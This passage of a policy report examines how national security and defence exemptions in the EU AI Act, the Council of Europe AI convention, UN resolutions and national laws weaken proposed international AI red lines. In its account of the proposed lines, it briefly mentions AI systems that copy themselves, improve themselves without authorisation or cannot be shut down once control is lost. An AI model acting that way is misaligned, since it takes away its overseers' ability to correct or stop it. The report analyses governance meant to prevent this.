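# National security exemptions in AI rules and what they mean for international red lines

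## What are AI red lines, and what does a national security exemption do to them?

An AI red line is an agreed ban on a use, behaviour or capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that the parties judge too dangerous to permit. A national security exemption is a clause that excludes defence, military or national security activity from a rule. Scientists, former heads of state and UN officials have asked governments for red lines that apply everywhere, but most of the binding AI rules that governments have adopted so far exclude their own armed forces and security services. Some of the proposed red lines, such as a ban on letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, would apply almost only to armed forces.

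Scientists were already using the phrase "red lines" in March 2024, when Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety. FAR.AI, the research organisation whose Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting, reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the scientists wanted red lines in AI development to prevent catastrophe.

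### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A ban on a use forbids people to do something with an AI system. For example, it could forbid governments to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The system could be quite ordinary, because the ban applies to how people use it. A ban on a behaviour requires the developer to make sure that a system never does something in operation, such as copying itself onto other computers without permission. A ban on a capability forbids anyone to build or release a model that could do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, whether or not a user ever asks for that help.

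An inspector would need different evidence for each kind of red line. To show that a government has broken a ban on a use of AI, the inspector has to learn about orders and procedures, which armed forces guard closely. A forbidden behaviour leaves traces in a system's logs. A tester can find a forbidden capability before anyone has used it to do harm.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known request for such prohibitions is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched during the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025 by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. In the launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations.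 By July 2026 the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations. Some signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, work for the companies that a red line would bind.

The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the lines operational and robustly enforced by then. In the FAQ on the same website, the organisers outline a more modest timetable, in which a General Assembly resolution might invite negotiations by that date, or a group of willing states might open them.

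By early December 2026, governments had produced statements of principle but no agreement of this kind. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines in September (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. They also suggested a new international body that would convene states when capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier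 AI models*).

Two of the campaign's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, joined the group AI Safety Connect in welcoming that statement and asking for more. Their joint *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) recalled the end-2026 deadline, urged governments to open negotiations at once, and gave priority to a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. In November, France signed a declaration with five other governments and ten companies. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and affirmed that every actor is accountable for its part. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", as The Times of Israel reported in *UN chief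 calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His target is almost a year later than the campaign's.

The campaign defines red lines more strictly than any of those statements, as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same phrase. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop or use chemical weapons, a promise that applies above all to armies. If the phrase means the same in the campaign's definition, an AI red line allows no military exemption.

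The organisers offer ten illustrative lines. Six concern uses:

- delegating nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI
- deploying weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deceiving users into thinking that they are talking to a human
- generating child sexual abuse material, or hidden manipulation of minors
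- manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion

The other four, on behaviours, cover the uncontrolled release of cyber-offensive agents, the deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that people cannot switch off immediately after losing control of them. The campaign endorses none of the ten. Its organisers say the definitions must come from talks between scientists and diplomats.

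Their categories are imprecise. They explain "behaviours" as what AI systems can do, which is closer to a capability, and the red line on self-replication would ban developing a system that is merely capable of it. This imprecision is harmless in an open letter but would be a problem in a treaty, because a state that had promised to prevent a behaviour could keep a model with the matching capability on its servers and claim to have broken no rule.

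The organisers do not say in the FAQ whether the red lines would bind armed forces. Parts of their proposal suggest that the lines would. Nuclear command is a military matter, autonomous weapons are almost entirely one, and the lines on mass surveillance and cyber operations would probably cover intelligence services. The organisers also propose a verification body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check AI systems "from any company or country". Other passages fit a civilian reading better. The text that people signed would hold "all advanced AI providers" to shared thresholds, a phrase that describes companies better than armed forces, and the organisers model the behaviour lines on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The omission is understandable in a text meant to gather signatures from people with differing views, but treaty drafters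 would have to specify whether the lines cover armed forces.

### The obstacle that the Athens Roundtable named

Ten weeks after the launch, on 4 December 2025, The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed session in London, where the question came up directly. The session was part of the seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, and the participants came from governments, universities, civil society, national AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records the discussion and cautions that the specific lines and recommendations had notable support in the groups but not full consensus.

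The Global Call's FAQ sorts red lines into only two categories, uses and behaviours. In the London report, The Future Society, one of the Call's organisers, treats capabilities as a separate category to prohibit, and the report's nuclear example shows why this is worth doing. The Call's example of a red line forbids governments to delegate launch authority to AI. Participants in London discussed an international prohibition on any AI system capable of executing or triggering a launch autonomously. Under the Call's line, a state could still build such a system and promise never to connect it, whereas the prohibition discussed in London would bar the state from having the system at all.

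"National Security Exemptions" is the fourth of six obstacles the participants saw to red lines on loss of control, which is when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. They expected governments and frontier AI companies to cite national security and the need to win a race against adversaries such as China, and then to claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

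This would work as an exemption even though nobody in the scenario invokes a clause and the developer claims to comply. It would be possible because many of the proposed lines contain a qualifier about human control. The Call's line on self-replication forbids systems that copy themselves "without explicit human authorization", and a defence ministry can give that authorisation. Its line on autonomous weapons depends on "meaningful human control". The London participants doubted that outsiders could ever verify whether an officer was weighing a machine's recommendation or rubber-stamping it. A line with no written exemption could therefore have one in practice. The participants also warned that states might add carve-outs and loopholes later, when writing an international text into national law.

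### The forms an exemption can take

Written exemptions differ in the fact that takes an activity outside the rule.

- By actor: the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, does not apply to warships.
- By purpose: the EU AI Act leaves out AI systems that anyone, public or private, uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- By activity: the same Act leaves out systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research.
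- By the forum's mandate: the General Assembly confined the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to the non-military domain, so delegates there need no clause to keep armies out.
- By a state's own declaration: under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state can declare that it will not accept compulsory proceedings over its military activities.

Who escapes a rule depends on whether its exemption is defined by actor, purpose or research activity. If the exemption covers only armed forces, the rule still binds a private company that trains a model under a defence contract. If it covers defence purposes, the company is exempt too, at least for that product, though a test of exclusive purpose is hard to apply to a model that both banks and air forces use. Research exemptions may be riskier for frontier AI than they look, because a dangerous capability appears during training, before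 anyone has put the model to any purpose. Exempting research could therefore free a laboratory from the rule at the stage a capability red line is meant to govern.

Exemption through a forum's mandate is the hardest to see, because the forum's text may never mention the military. UN diplomacy has separated military AI from other AI for years. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg for *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, dated the UN's AI debates to 2013, when a special rapporteur raised the question of autonomous weapons. States now discuss those weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where one objection can stop a decision. AP reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that the latest round ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. If one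 forum may not discuss military AI and the other cannot agree on it, military AI stays without a treaty even though no government has had to ask for an exemption.

A declaration lets the state that benefits from it make the decision. In the law of the sea example, the effect is mild because the declaration removes the tribunal's jurisdiction but leaves the state's duties in place. A red line would be much weaker if each party could declare which of its own programmes were covered.

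### Exemption and limitation

Governments can also protect their security interests in a treaty through a limitation, which keeps the rule in force and requires the state to justify each departure from it. Under an exemption, the rule does not apply within the exempted area, so a state cannot breach it there and owes nobody an explanation.

Human rights law relies heavily on limitations. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, including against intelligence services. A state may interfere only if its law provides for the interference, the aim is on a short list that includes national security, and the measure is necessary in a democratic society. Because the Convention does not exempt intelligence services, the applicants in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) could challenge British surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that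 a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, but it found that the British system violated Article 8, in part because no body independent of the executive authorised the warrants.

Suppose a defence laboratory trains a model that can copy itself across networks. If the red line has a national security exemption, the laboratory has broken no rule, and other states have no standing to ask about it. Under a red line with a limitation instead, the ban applies, and the government would have to show a legal basis and a security need that no safer experiment could meet. Somebody outside the laboratory would also have to be able to examine that claim, which is a demanding condition for secret military work. Without such review, a limitation would in practice be close to an exemption.

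Strictly, the Global Call's definition excludes both, because a prohibition does not hold "under any circumstances" if a state may justify departing from it. But drafters can make almost any rule absolute by narrowing what it prohibits. For example, "No civilian developer shall, under any circumstances, release a self-replicating system" has no exceptions, but it does not apply to armies.

The argument over military AI is partly about which version of a red line states would adopt. The countries that build the most advanced systems would give up less under a line that exempts armed forces, so they might join it sooner, while a line that binds armed forces might attract mainly states with little to give up. The Call's organisers cite the Mine Ban Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as proof that a coalition can write binding law when the largest military powers refuse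 to join, but a power that stays out of a treaty is as free of it as one with an exemption. The argument is also about what each version would cover once states had adopted it, which may differ for a nuclear launch, a self-replicating system and a model that can help someone make a bioweapon.

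## How do the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention exclude defence and national security?

The EU AI Act of 2024 is a law that applies directly in the European Union's 27 member states. The framework convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states. Countries outside Europe can also join the convention. Both the Act and the convention exclude defence and national security, but their wording and some of their reasons differ.

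The Act's exclusion matters for red lines because Article 5 is the closest thing in binding law to a list of them. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and manipulation that causes significant harm, among other practices. These bans do not apply to anything outside the Act's scope, so a security service that scored citizens on their behaviour for national security purposes would not breach Article 5, although it might well breach human rights law.

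### The wording of Article 2(3)

The EU AI Act's exclusion is in the three sentences of Article 2(3). *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in the Act's preamble, explains it. A recital guides courts when they interpret a law, but it cannot override the articles.

Under the opening sentence of Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply in areas outside EU law and does not affect member states' competences over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. If an intelligence agency hires a company to run an interception system, the exclusion covers the company as well as the agency. Defence does not appear in that sentence.

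The next sentence excludes AI systems in so far as anyone, public or private, sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if they have altered the system first. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, it covers a private manufacturer's military targeting software but probably not a defence ministry's use of AI to allocate nursery places on a base.

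Under Recital 24, if a company markets a system for civilian purposes and an army then uses it for military ones, the military use stays outside the Act. A single civilian sale therefore does not bring the system under the Act for every user, although the word "exclusively" could be read that way on its own. The test applies separately to each sale and each use, so a company can have duties as the system's provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a system and brings it to market) while the army has none as its user.

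The opening sentence of the AI Act's recital on military systems omits the word "exclusively", which appears in the article. Governments could cite this omission to argue for a wider exclusion, but the argument is weak because the same recital later includes systems with mixed purposes in the Act's scope.

The remaining sentence of Article 2(3) excludes AI systems abroad whose output is used in the Union only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act otherwise covers providers and users abroad when people in the Union use what their systems produce, so that a company cannot avoid the rules by keeping its servers elsewhere. Without this exclusion, an American firm that analysed satellite images on its own computers and sent the results to the Polish army would come under the Act, even if it had never sold a system in Europe.

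### A worked example

Suppose a company builds a system that identifies people in camera footage and supplies it to an army to guard its bases. Because the system's only purpose is military, neither the company nor the army has duties under the Act, such as documenting the training data or assessing the system before it goes into use.

The company then sells the system to the border police. Under Recital 24, a military system used for civilian, law enforcement or public security purposes, even temporarily, falls within the Act. Identifying people at borders is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so once the high-risk duties take effect, the company will need a risk management process, technical documentation, provision for human oversight, and a pre-sale assessment showing that the system meets the rules. If the army had lent its copy to the police instead, the police would have to ensure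 compliance, because they would be the ones using the system for the new purpose.

A government could try to avoid the AI Act's rules by calling a border operation a matter of national security. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), reported that civil society groups feared this would happen, with border management as a likely case. The EU's definitions make the tactic easier, because national security and public security protect much the same interests. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes threats to national security, which are serious and either present or foreseeable, from the general and permanent risk of disturbances and crime that public security covers. A manufacturer cannot easily apply that distinction at the time of sale, because the same camera might be used to monitor a smuggling route one month and a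 border crisis staged by a hostile neighbour the next.

In the final case, the company offers the system to both customers. The Act covers a product with one excluded purpose and one ordinary purpose, so the provider must comply. The army may still use its copy for military purposes without applying the Act. Vogiatzoglou expects such suppliers to need at least two versions, one compliant and one not. They could also sell the compliant version to everyone, and the army would then receive the Act's safeguards even though no rule required them. The Verfassungsblog article concludes that building systems solely for national security to avoid the Act might not be profitable. That seems plausible for cameras and databases, but less so for products that defence ministries spend enough on to support a separate military version.

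### Does the clause cover a model trained for a defence ministry?

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained component, and a system combines a model with an interface and other parts so that people can use it. A separate chapter sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and go into many different systems. Providers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties are the closest the Act comes to the proposed red lines on dangerous capabilities. The defence and national security exclusion in Article 2(3) covers only "AI systems" and does not mention models.

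Unlike the national security exclusion, the research exclusion in Article 2(6) mentions models. It covers "AI systems or AI models", and their output, if they are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This suggests that the legislators would have named models in the national security exclusion if they had meant to exclude them. The Court of Justice has also long held that security exceptions to EU law must be read strictly, as Verfassungsblog notes. On this reading, a contractor that trained a general-purpose model and supplied it to a defence ministry would have to meet the Act's obligations for models, even though the ministry's finished system was exempt.

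There are good arguments that the Act exempts models used for defence or national security. The sentence about member state competences applies to the whole Act, so a government could invoke it for any model that serves national security. It would also be odd for the Union to regulate the main component of a weapon system but not the system itself.

The strongest argument is that the duties on models begin only when a provider places the model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A ministry that trains a model in its own laboratory and keeps it there has not placed it on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development on any model before it reaches the market, regardless of who the customer is.

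A ministry's own model is therefore outside the Act in practice, almost regardless of Article 2(3). If a company sells the same model to the public, the company must meet the Act's duties for models, but the Act still does not restrict the ministry's military use. It is uncertain whether those duties apply to a contractor that builds a model only for a ministry. The text favours applying them, but the treaty rules on national security make it hard to imagine the Commission enforcing them against a government's wishes.

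### How the clause grew

The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had a much shorter clause. It excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. The preamble narrowed this exclusion further by linking it to uses under the Union's common foreign and security policy.

The member states' governments wanted a much broader exclusion. They adopt EU laws jointly with the European Parliament through the Council of the European Union, which is separate from the Council of Europe. Their common position of December 2022 excluded activities concerning the military, defence or national security, added the words about the type of entity and the rule on output, and dropped the word "exclusively". Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's short clause.

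The final text mostly follows the governments' version. Its exclusion covers national security, applies to private entities, and extends to the use of a system's output. But the text restores the word "exclusively", along with the rule that a provider selling for both military and civilian purposes must comply. This was a significant correction for general-purpose technology, because under the Council's draft a company could have argued that its military sales were outside the Act even when it sold the same product to civilians.

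### The legal justification and the Court's 2020 judgments

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the national security and defence exclusions separately. For national security, it cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the special nature and operational needs of security work. For defence, it cites the same article and the Treaty's chapter on defence policy. It also calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities.

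Article 4(2) makes member states responsible for national security but does not determine what rules they should adopt. Any member state could apply the AI Act's duties to its own intelligence services through national law. The argument from international law is weaker for frontier AI than for weapons, because international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, has no equivalent of the Act's duty to evaluate a general-purpose model for systemic risks before anyone has decided how to use it.

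Governments had a recent reason to want the wording on private entities. On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice decided two groups of surveillance cases. *Privacy International* concerned a British law under which ministers ordered telecoms companies to hand bulk communications data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies retain such data about all their customers. The governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because they were protecting national security, which was their sole responsibility.

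The Court rejected the argument. A national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable, and a state that imposes duties on companies whose data processing falls under EU law must follow that law. The privacy directive in question excluded only measures that the state carried out itself, without imposing obligations on the companies.

The Court rejected the exemption that the governments had claimed but allowed some surveillance under conditions. A state facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable may order companies to retain everyone's data for a limited time, provided that a court or an independent body can review the order.

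Four months after the judgments, the governments added a defence and national security exclusion covering both public and private actors to their draft of a new ePrivacy regulation. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw that proposal, but by then almost the same wording had become law in the AI Act. In Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou argues that the Act's clause fails to reflect the Court's distinction between purely governmental action and action that involves companies. The Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which overrides regulations such as the AI Act, so the clause is arguably open to challenge.

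One reply is that the judgments interpreted a directive that already covered telecoms companies. The Court held that governments could not use national security to escape a law that otherwise applied to them. The AI Act's legislators defined the law's scope themselves, and they are generally free to regulate less than the treaties would permit. This is a good answer to the claim that the clause is invalid, but it does not settle how widely courts should read "national security" or "exclusively". On that question, the older rule of strict interpretation still favours the critics.

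When *La Quadrature du Net* returned to the French Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, the French government asked it to find that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. In April 2021 the judges refused, but they held that the threat to France justified continuing to retain everyone's connection data, subject to periodic review. They also reserved the right to set EU law aside if it deprived constitutional requirements, including national security, of effective protection. A ruling against the AI Act's exclusion would meet the same resistance.

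Other EU laws continue to apply, so the exclusion arguably changes less than it seems to. Verfassungsblog explains that if a security service's AI system uses personal data that internet companies collected, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still cover the companies and their data. But data protection law does not cover systems that process no personal data, or only data about people outside the Union. It therefore offers little protection against the dangers that red lines on frontier AI address, such as a military model that can copy itself across networks or help to design a pathogen.

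### What the EU can negotiate

The division of powers behind Article 2(3) also limits the treaties the Union can make. Defence falls under its common foreign and security policy, where governments normally decide by unanimity and the EU Treaty rules out legislation. The AI Act rests instead on the Union's powers over the internal market and data protection. Only the Union can conclude a treaty that could affect common EU rules of this kind. The AI Act contains such rules for civilian AI but none for military AI, so the Union has no exclusive power over a treaty on the latter.

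The member states would have to negotiate and ratify such a treaty themselves, or agree unanimously to act through the Union. They took the first course with the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which each state ratified individually after the Council had authorised them to accept the parts that fell under EU trade law. In 2026 the European Parliament asked for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation and with the EU in a leading role, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The Union could lead the diplomacy for such an agreement, but its signature alone could not bind the armed forces of its 27 member states.

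The Commission negotiated the Council of Europe convention for the Union with these limits. Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, interviewed participants for his history of the talks, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). He recounts that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the member states gave them a mandate in November 2022, while the AI Act was still going through the EU's institutions. They wanted a treaty that would not conflict with the Act. The Council of the EU's 2024 decision authorising signature provides that the Union will implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The exclusions in Article 2(3) of the Act therefore carry over to the Union's implementation of the convention.

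### Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention

The convention requires its parties to keep AI activities, from a system's design to its retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It bans no particular use, and Article 16 only requires each party to assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Because the convention sets no red lines, the exclusions in Article 3 release governments only from general duties.

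Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe convention does not require a party to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. A government may still apply it to its intelligence services if it wishes. The exemption comes with an understanding that the activities remain consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) adds that any interference with human rights must respect the essence of those rights and meet the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality in the treaties that bind the party.

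A British intelligence service already has to meet these conditions under the European Convention on Human Rights. Parties outside Europe are bound only by obligations they have accepted in other treaties, such as the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A government that used AI for unlawful surveillance in the name of national security would breach those treaties.

Whether it would also breach the AI convention is unclear. One could argue that a party loses the exemption if it disregards the understanding, or that the understanding only restates duties that exist anyway. The report does not settle the question, and it states that it is not an authoritative interpretation.

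The convention treats mixed purposes much as the AI Act does. Its exception applies to an activity only in so far as it relates to protecting national security, and the treaty still covers a dual-use system (one with both civilian and military or security applications) for its other intended purposes. The treaty also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, unless the state's national security interests are at stake. That condition can lead to the same dispute over labels as in the border police example.

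The convention's research exemption, in Article 3(3), is narrower than the AI Act's. It covers research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would probably cover a civilian laboratory's test of a self-copying system on the open internet, where the system could break into people's accounts, but not the same test on an isolated machine. The parties have also promised to exchange information about risks that arise in research. These provisions don't affect defence laboratories, because their work is outside the convention on other grounds.

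Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence from the convention's scope without conditions. The drafters took the language from the Council of Europe's founding Statute of 1949, which excludes national defence from the organisation's own scope. The negotiators could hardly have covered defence without exceeding the Council's mandate. According to the Council's report, the exemption does not imply that no international law applies to AI in national defence.

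The convention defines neither national defence nor national security, although only the national security exemption carries conditions. A government whose intelligence agency is part of its defence ministry could classify that agency's AI as defence and avoid even the national security exemption's reminder about human rights. For example, the National Security Agency, the largest American signals intelligence agency, is part of the Department of Defense.

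### From the drafts to the final text

Because of the Council of Europe's Statute, covering defence was never a serious option. The scope article in the convention's January 2023 draft already excluded AI systems used for national defence. Negotiators later added the separate paragraph on national security and the conditions attached to it.

It is hard to establish which government asked for what. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, found that the negotiating committee published four drafts but held its drafting sessions in confidence. The published papers from the ten plenary sessions do not record individual states' positions. She compared the documents and found that the level of protection fell as the talks went on, mainly because the drafters decided to regulate private actors only indirectly. Each party chooses whether to apply the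 convention's principles to companies or to take "other appropriate measures".

According to Hoxtell's interview-based account, the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations over the Council of Europe convention. The Biden administration saw the convention as a way for democracies to agree on responsible government use of AI, and as a tool for competing with China. Because it had no comprehensive domestic AI law to guide its position, it preferred high-level principles that would apply only to public bodies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported its call for flexibility. The Commission and many EU governments, including France and Germany, accepted a less demanding text because they preferred broad participation and because the AI Act would bind them whatever the convention said. Civil society groups had asked for independent oversight and explicit prohibitions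 on unacceptable uses, and warned that without enforceable rights the treaty would amount to a declaration of principles.

### Did the concessions bring members?

The negotiators gave up strength in exchange for participation, so it is fair to count the participants. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Norway and five smaller European states signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* divides as follows:

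| Group | Signed | Ratified by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, on behalf of its 27 members | 1 | 1 |
| Council of Europe states outside the EU | 15 of 19 | 0 |
| Observer states that joined the negotiations | 5 of 11 | 0 |

Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru took part in the talks on the Council of Europe convention as observers but have not signed it. China did not take part.

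Before ratifying, a signatory is not bound by the treaty's duties, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The European Parliament consented to the Union's membership by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Union then ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

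The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. Only the Union had ratified by late October 2026, so the convention cannot be in force in December. Even if four more states had ratified before the end of October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

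The exemptions may well have helped to win the signatures of the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, all of which have advanced military AI programmes. Nobody can show this, because governments were never offered a version of the convention without the exemptions, and because they gained a second large concession at the same time. This allowed them to decline to apply the principles directly to private companies, which was one of the main points of dispute in Hoxtell's interviews. Neither concession has so far been enough to produce ratifications, and two years later none of the states that asked for flexibility had joined.

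The convention imposes no defence duties, so they cannot explain the delay in ratification. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio based on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests other causes. Ratification takes parliamentary time and legal preparation. It would also create a conference of the parties, which could not punish anyone but would interpret the convention, follow its implementation and gradually build shared expectations. Governments that regard AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security may be wary of any body that could later limit their freedom, especially if their competitors stay out.

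If that explanation is right, a written exemption does not fully reassure a security-minded government, which must also trust the other parties to keep interpreting it the same way. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but for now works mainly as a signal. A state can earn credit for supporting human rights in AI by signing, and ratifying would add obligations but little further credit. The Union had less reason to hesitate than the others because it had already adopted the AI Act, which it could use to meet most of the convention's requirements.

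## How common are such exemptions, and what rules apply to military AI instead?

Exclusions like those in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention also exist at the United Nations and in national law. The UN General Assembly treats military and non-military AI as separate subjects and discusses them in different meetings.

### The UN's "non-military domain"

*Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) was the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI (number 78/265). The preamble limits its scope by defining "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" as systems "in the non-military domain". Most of the resolution concerns economic development and access to technology for poorer countries. Fifty-five states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, sponsored the draft, and the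 Assembly adopted it without a vote.

In paragraph 5, which comes nearest to a red line, the Assembly called on all states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The paragraph refers to AI systems in general and omits the defined phrase, so a lawyer could argue that it covers military systems too. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta cite it as a foundation for rules on military AI. The argument is a stretch because the resolution is about sustainable development and its sponsors set military systems aside in the preamble. The resolution is also only a recommendation.

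Later texts have similar limits. The Global Digital Compact is the agreement on digital cooperation that world leaders adopted at the UN's Summit of the Future.

| Text | Adopted | Words that set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 | March 2024 | "in the non-military domain" |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | "in the non-military domain" |
| Resolution 79/239, on military AI | December 2024 | "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain" |
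| Resolution 79/325, on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | August 2025 | "limited to the non-military domain" |

States tightened the non-military limit in resolution 79/325 during the negotiations. In a June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase about the non-military domain described only the Global Digital Compact. The next draft added that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July, the text also limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain, and this wording survived into the UN General Assembly's final *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the earlier drafts, the Panel's scientists could have argued that they were free to write a chapter on military uses, but they cannot argue this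 under the final text.

Neither body can adopt a red line, even for companies. The Panel's 40 members write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary. The exclusion still matters because governments that later negotiate rules are likely to draw on the Panel's reports, which will not cover military AI. The Assembly can reconsider both mandates at a review during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

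The UN's limit is narrower than the EU's because it mentions only the military, not national security. A civilian intelligence agency is not obviously part of the military domain, so the Panel could presumably study its systems. But none of these resolutions defines where that domain ends. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* lists counter-terrorism operations and border security among "military and security applications", whereas the EU AI Act ordinarily treats a border police force's camera system as a civilian matter.

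### National and state laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not apply to AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. The Korean government therefore has to identify what it exempts, whereas under the EU AI Act a manufacturer can decide that its product has an exclusively military purpose. The decree makes the exemption easier for outsiders to see, although the government both writes the decree and benefits from it. A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would exclude systems for national defence alone.

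In the United States, individual states have passed the main laws on frontier AI, and the federal constitution prevents them from regulating the federal armed forces. A frontier AI law in California, New York or Illinois can therefore impose duties on companies that supply the Pentagon, but not on the Pentagon itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It has no general exemption for defence work, but it makes three concessions to the federal government:

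- Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government.
- Its duties give way where they strictly conflict with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency.
- A developer may redact its published documents to protect national security.

Of these concessions, the one on contracts matters most to military developers. A company that sells a model to the public must still comply with the California act for that model, even if an army also buys it. But the federal government could write terms into a defence contract that override some of the act's duties, and the public might never see them.

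### What a survey of twenty jurisdictions found

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules on general-purpose AI in places that host no frontier developer. Its sample includes the EU, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya. One of its five authors works at The Future Society, a co-organiser of the Global Call.

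The researchers worked from primary texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing risks, on evaluating models and verifying claims about them, on prohibitions and detecting breaches, and on reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found no provision, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

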